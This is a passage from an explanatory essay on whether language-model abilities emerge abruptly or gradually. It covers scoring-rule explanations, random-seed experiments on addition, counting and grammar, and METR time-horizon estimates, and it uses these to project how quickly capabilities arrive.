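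Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed a different explanation in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 97%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 74%. A benchmark that scores only whole answers would therefore make the model seem to have learned almost nothing until late, even though its accuracy per token improved steadily.

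Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that prediction error was already falling at model sizes where the score was still close to chance. But they thought the scoring rule was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites Schaeffer's own estimate that 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, remain emergent.

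The scoring rule, like a pass mark, is part of the definition of the property. Schaeffer's argument is therefore a reason not to infer a sudden change inside the model from a sudden change in its score, but the change in score still matters to someone who needs the whole answer to be correct.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude that smoother scores remove some of the jumps in measured ability but not all. They consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they ask instead whether a simple mechanism inside the network explains the ability. By their account, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested this way.

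### One task, hundreds of training runs

A chart with one training run at each size can't separate the effect of size from luck. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained many copies of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

In the main task, small language models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints that marked the digit positions and with answers written backwards. They then had to add 40-digit numbers, which a model can do only if it has learned a general procedure. The experiment used 200 random seeds at each model size. One series varied the width of a six-layer network twelvefold, and another varied the depth from one layer to twelve.

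At many model sizes, some runs added 40-digit numbers well and others failed almost completely, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually over the same range of sizes, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

The first triangle in a random graph follows the same pattern, appearing suddenly in each graph but gradually across many graphs. This pattern makes charts of single runs hard to read. Suppose the share of successful runs is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes, and we train one model at each size. The chance of one clean jump from failure to success is about 57%, and the jump could fall between any two neighboring sizes. Most of the remaining charts go up and down.

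Zhao and colleagues found such differences in a second task, counting, which they trained with 250 seeds. Some seeds gave a nearly straight line as the models grew and others gave an abrupt jump, with the same data and the same settings. (They picked the most extreme of the 250 to illustrate this, and a seed has no meaningful connection between one model size and the next.)

Exact-match scoring could have produced the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues scored each addition by the model's worst prediction error on any single token, which changes continuously as the model's predictions change. The two clusters still appeared with this measure.

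#### Where the change was not gradual

The share of successful runs did jump at one depth and one width. With two layers, almost no network could add longer numbers, and with three layers a cluster of highly successful runs appeared. When width was varied, a similar cluster appeared at 128 units. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task needs. Most runs still failed at that size, and the typical run succeeded only in larger networks. On the counting task, one-layer networks of every width failed to count beyond their training length, although all of them were nearly perfect within it.

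Success on the counting task was also not monotonic in width. As four-layer networks became wider, the share of successful runs fell before it rose again, so average accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, even though the successful runs kept improving. Friedgut's theorem covers only monotone properties, which an increase in density can't destroy, so width can't serve as the density here.

#### Language models

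Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing models instead. In the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, they replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained each whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The main text reports 80 random seeds for each mixture, but the appendix reports 20 for the larger model.

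| Model | Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Above 20% | All around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around 25% or more |

Random guessing scores 25% on this exam, so the runs in the upper cluster differ from the others mainly in being able to answer in the required format. Some of them also recovered part of the original model's knowledge. The clusters persisted when Zhao and colleagues measured prediction error instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss showed only one cluster, so a developer watching only the loss would not see that only some runs had learned the format.

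The third experiment concerned English grammar. Turning "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question requires moving the main verb's auxiliary, "does", rather than the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models per setting and varied the share of other training sentences that favoured the correct rule. When that share reached 10%, average accuracy on sentences that tell the rules apart jumped from near 0% to 80%. At that share, some models followed the wrong rule and scored 0%, while others scored 80–100%.

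In this experiment, larger models applied one of the two rules more consistently, but not always the right one. The three-layer models' scores clustered around 70% because these models applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

Earlier studies had also found clusters across seeds in the grammar task, so that part of the result does not depend on one laboratory. The evidence for gradual change is weaker. It comes mainly from addition, and in the grammar experiment the share of successful models changed quickly with the data. The measured share is also less precise with fewer seeds. When half the runs succeed, its standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 seeds, 5.6 with 80 and 11 with 20.

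Zhao and colleagues kept the test length fixed, and a gradual change at one task length does not establish a coarse threshold, which requires the transition window to stay wide as the structure grows. One could test for this by training models to add 40-, 80- and 160-digit numbers and checking whether the range of model sizes over which success rises from 10% to 90% shrinks as the numbers get longer.

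### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures how AI agents perform on software tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks and records how long they take. An AI's 50% horizon is the time professionals need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate, and is shorter.

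Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need. This is the form in which every step has to be right, divided into very many short steps. If the failure rate is λ per minute, a task of t minutes succeeds with probability e^(−λt). The 80% horizon is then

log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.322

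times the 50% horizon, for any λ.

METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, is further from the prediction. On METR's original suite, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

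The last ratio is uncertain. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the 50% horizon. If the 80% figure stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.25 at the lower end of that interval. On an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, the 50% horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729.

In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference within the margin of error. The ratio between the two therefore stayed about constant while the tasks at the horizon grew from a few seconds to about an hour. If we treat a task's length as its size, this is how a coarse threshold behaves. The failure rate has to fall by about the same factor to master a long task as a short one.

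We can also use the horizon to estimate how long a capability takes to arrive. METR fits a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of human time, so the ratio of the 20% horizon to the 50% horizon equals the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that ratio is 10.7. The 50% horizon must therefore grow about 115-fold, or by 6.8 doublings, for success on a given task length to rise from 20% to 80%. At four months per doubling, that takes about 27 months. If the failure rate were constant over the length of a task, it would take 2.9 doublings, or 11 months.

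Four months is close to the 131 days that METR estimated for models released since 2023. Its estimate for models released since 2024 was 89 days, which would shorten the 27 months to 20.

METR attaches several warnings to these figures. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they are cleaner than real work because a program can check the score. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. In March 2026, after publishing the January figures used here, it corrected an error in its statistical method. The latest model METR added to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026. The same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

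### When an average hides many different tasks

A ratio of 0.09 seems to rule out a constant failure rate, and Ord changed his mind on similar grounds in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted curves that allow the failure rate to change during a task. In the best fit for every model, the rate fell as the task went on, so an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second.

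But a ratio this low can also arise when the failure rate is constant within every task. Suppose that 40% of tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes, so the chance of success halves with every 15 minutes of human time, and 60% have a half-life of ten hours. The average success rate falls to 80% at 14 minutes and to 50% at 158 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The difficult tasks cause most of the early failures, and later failures are rarer because mostly easy tasks are left. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote in 2025.

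*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that this is a general problem. If METR's logistic curve has an 80% horizon at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant failure rates reproduces the curve exactly, and mixtures of rising failure rates can reproduce it too. More data of the same kind would not distinguish constant rates from rising ones.

The same difficulty affects any smooth average. In the earlier models, for example, total performance improves smoothly although each skill appears abruptly. Michaud and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023).

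#### Running the same task twice

METR's data are more informative because its agents attempt each task several times. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually launches six runs per task. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

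Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that across 26 AI systems, all the runs of one system on one task had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% under a model in which runs are independent and the chance of success depends only on the system's ability and how long the task takes a human.

Zhao turns this agreement into a test of how the failure rate changes within a task. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) = e^(−λ·2t), which is the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. This holds for every λ, so it also holds for the average over tasks with different rates. The length at which an agent succeeds twice in a row half the time should therefore be exactly half of its 50% horizon. It should be less than half if failure rates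 fall during a task, and more than half if they rise.

In METR's data, requiring repeated successes usually shortens the time horizon by less than a constant failure rate would predict. Zhao's median estimates for the strongest models imply that requiring two successes shortens it by a factor of 1.3 on the original suite and 1.4 on the enlarged one, compared with 2 for a constant rate. In a preprint, Merlet Echavarría required four successes and found factors of about 2.3 and 2.4, compared with 4 for a constant rate.

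These results show no sign that failure rates fall during a task, and some sign that they rise. The finding that they rise is weaker. It held for all five of the strongest models on the original suite when Zhao compared runs launched at different times, but for only three of five on the enlarged suite. When Zhao used only the enlarged suite's tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed a rise. The test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, coding and drafting, which Zhao reports checking personally.

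A rising failure rate could mean that errors accumulate, making an agent more likely to fail in its second hour than in its first. It could also mean that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard for an AI as a one-hour task. To find out which, METR or others would have to run agents on the same task cut off at different lengths.

#### The window of a single task

Zhao's estimates also imply a window for single tasks, which can be far narrower than the average curve's. In Zhao's model, the chance of success is e^(−H), where H grows as a power k of the task's length. The chance falls from 90% to 10% when H grows by a factor of 21.85, which means the length grows by a factor of 21.85^(1/k). With the median estimates of k, the length grows by a factor of 3.4 on the original suite and 4.9 on the enlarged one.

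The table compares this with the average curves. It assumes that improving the model has the same effect as shortening the task, and that the 50% horizon doubles every four months.

| 10–90% window | Growth in 50% horizon | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,800-fold | 10.8 | 43 months |
| Average over tasks, GPT-5 | 52-fold | 5.7 | 23 months |
| Constant failure rate | 21.85-fold | 4.4 | 18 months |
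| Single task, enlarged suite | 4.9-fold | 2.3 | 9 months |
| Single task, original suite | 3.4-fold | 1.7 | 7 months |

A rough check on GPT-5 agrees with the last row. On the curve that Zhao fitted, the average success rate near GPT-5's horizon changes by about 19 percentage points for each doubling of the horizon. If this change comes from tasks passing one after another from "never" to "always", and a third of them are in transition at any time, each transition lasts about 0.33/0.19, or 1.7, doublings. Both calculations use the same METR data, so their agreement does not make the data more reliable.

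By these estimates, the average success rate on five-hour tasks may climb for two years or more, while a given five-hour task goes from rarely possible to nearly certain in well under a year. The gradual rise in the average mostly reflects differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. The average curve would look nearly the same if every task had a sharp threshold.

### From windows to calendar time

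Time horizons come with a measured rate of growth. For other capabilities, we can return to the assumption that the density p grows as a power of the scale of training. Suppose that the power is a and that we measure scale by training compute, which grows g-fold each year. If p has to grow by a factor r, crossing the window takes

log r / (a · log g) years.

If r = 2.8, as for the triangle, and compute grows fivefold a year, crossing the window takes 0.6 years when a = 1 and 2.1 years when a = 0.3. The table gives the same calculation for other windows.

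| Property | Threshold | r | Years if a = 1 | Years if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success anywhere, one ingredient | Coarse | 21.85 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| One success anywhere, three ingredients | Coarse | 2.80 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Fixed list of five ingredients | Coarse | 1.55 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Connectivity, a million vertices | Sharp | 1.24 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

How long a capability takes to appear depends as much on the exponent a as on the width of the threshold window, and Friedgut's theorem does not constrain a. If a = 1 and a developer releases a new model every six months, a capability that needs five particular ingredients can go from 10% to 90% between two releases, even though its threshold is coarse. If a were 0.1, connectivity among a million skills, which has a sharp threshold, would take 1.3 years to appear, twice as long as the three-ingredient search takes when a = 1.

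There is also no guarantee that *a* stays the same as models improve. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere the relation is close to a straight line. Raising the 50% horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Converting doublings to months has the same weakness, because it assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in the current suite, so the curve could flatten or steepen again.
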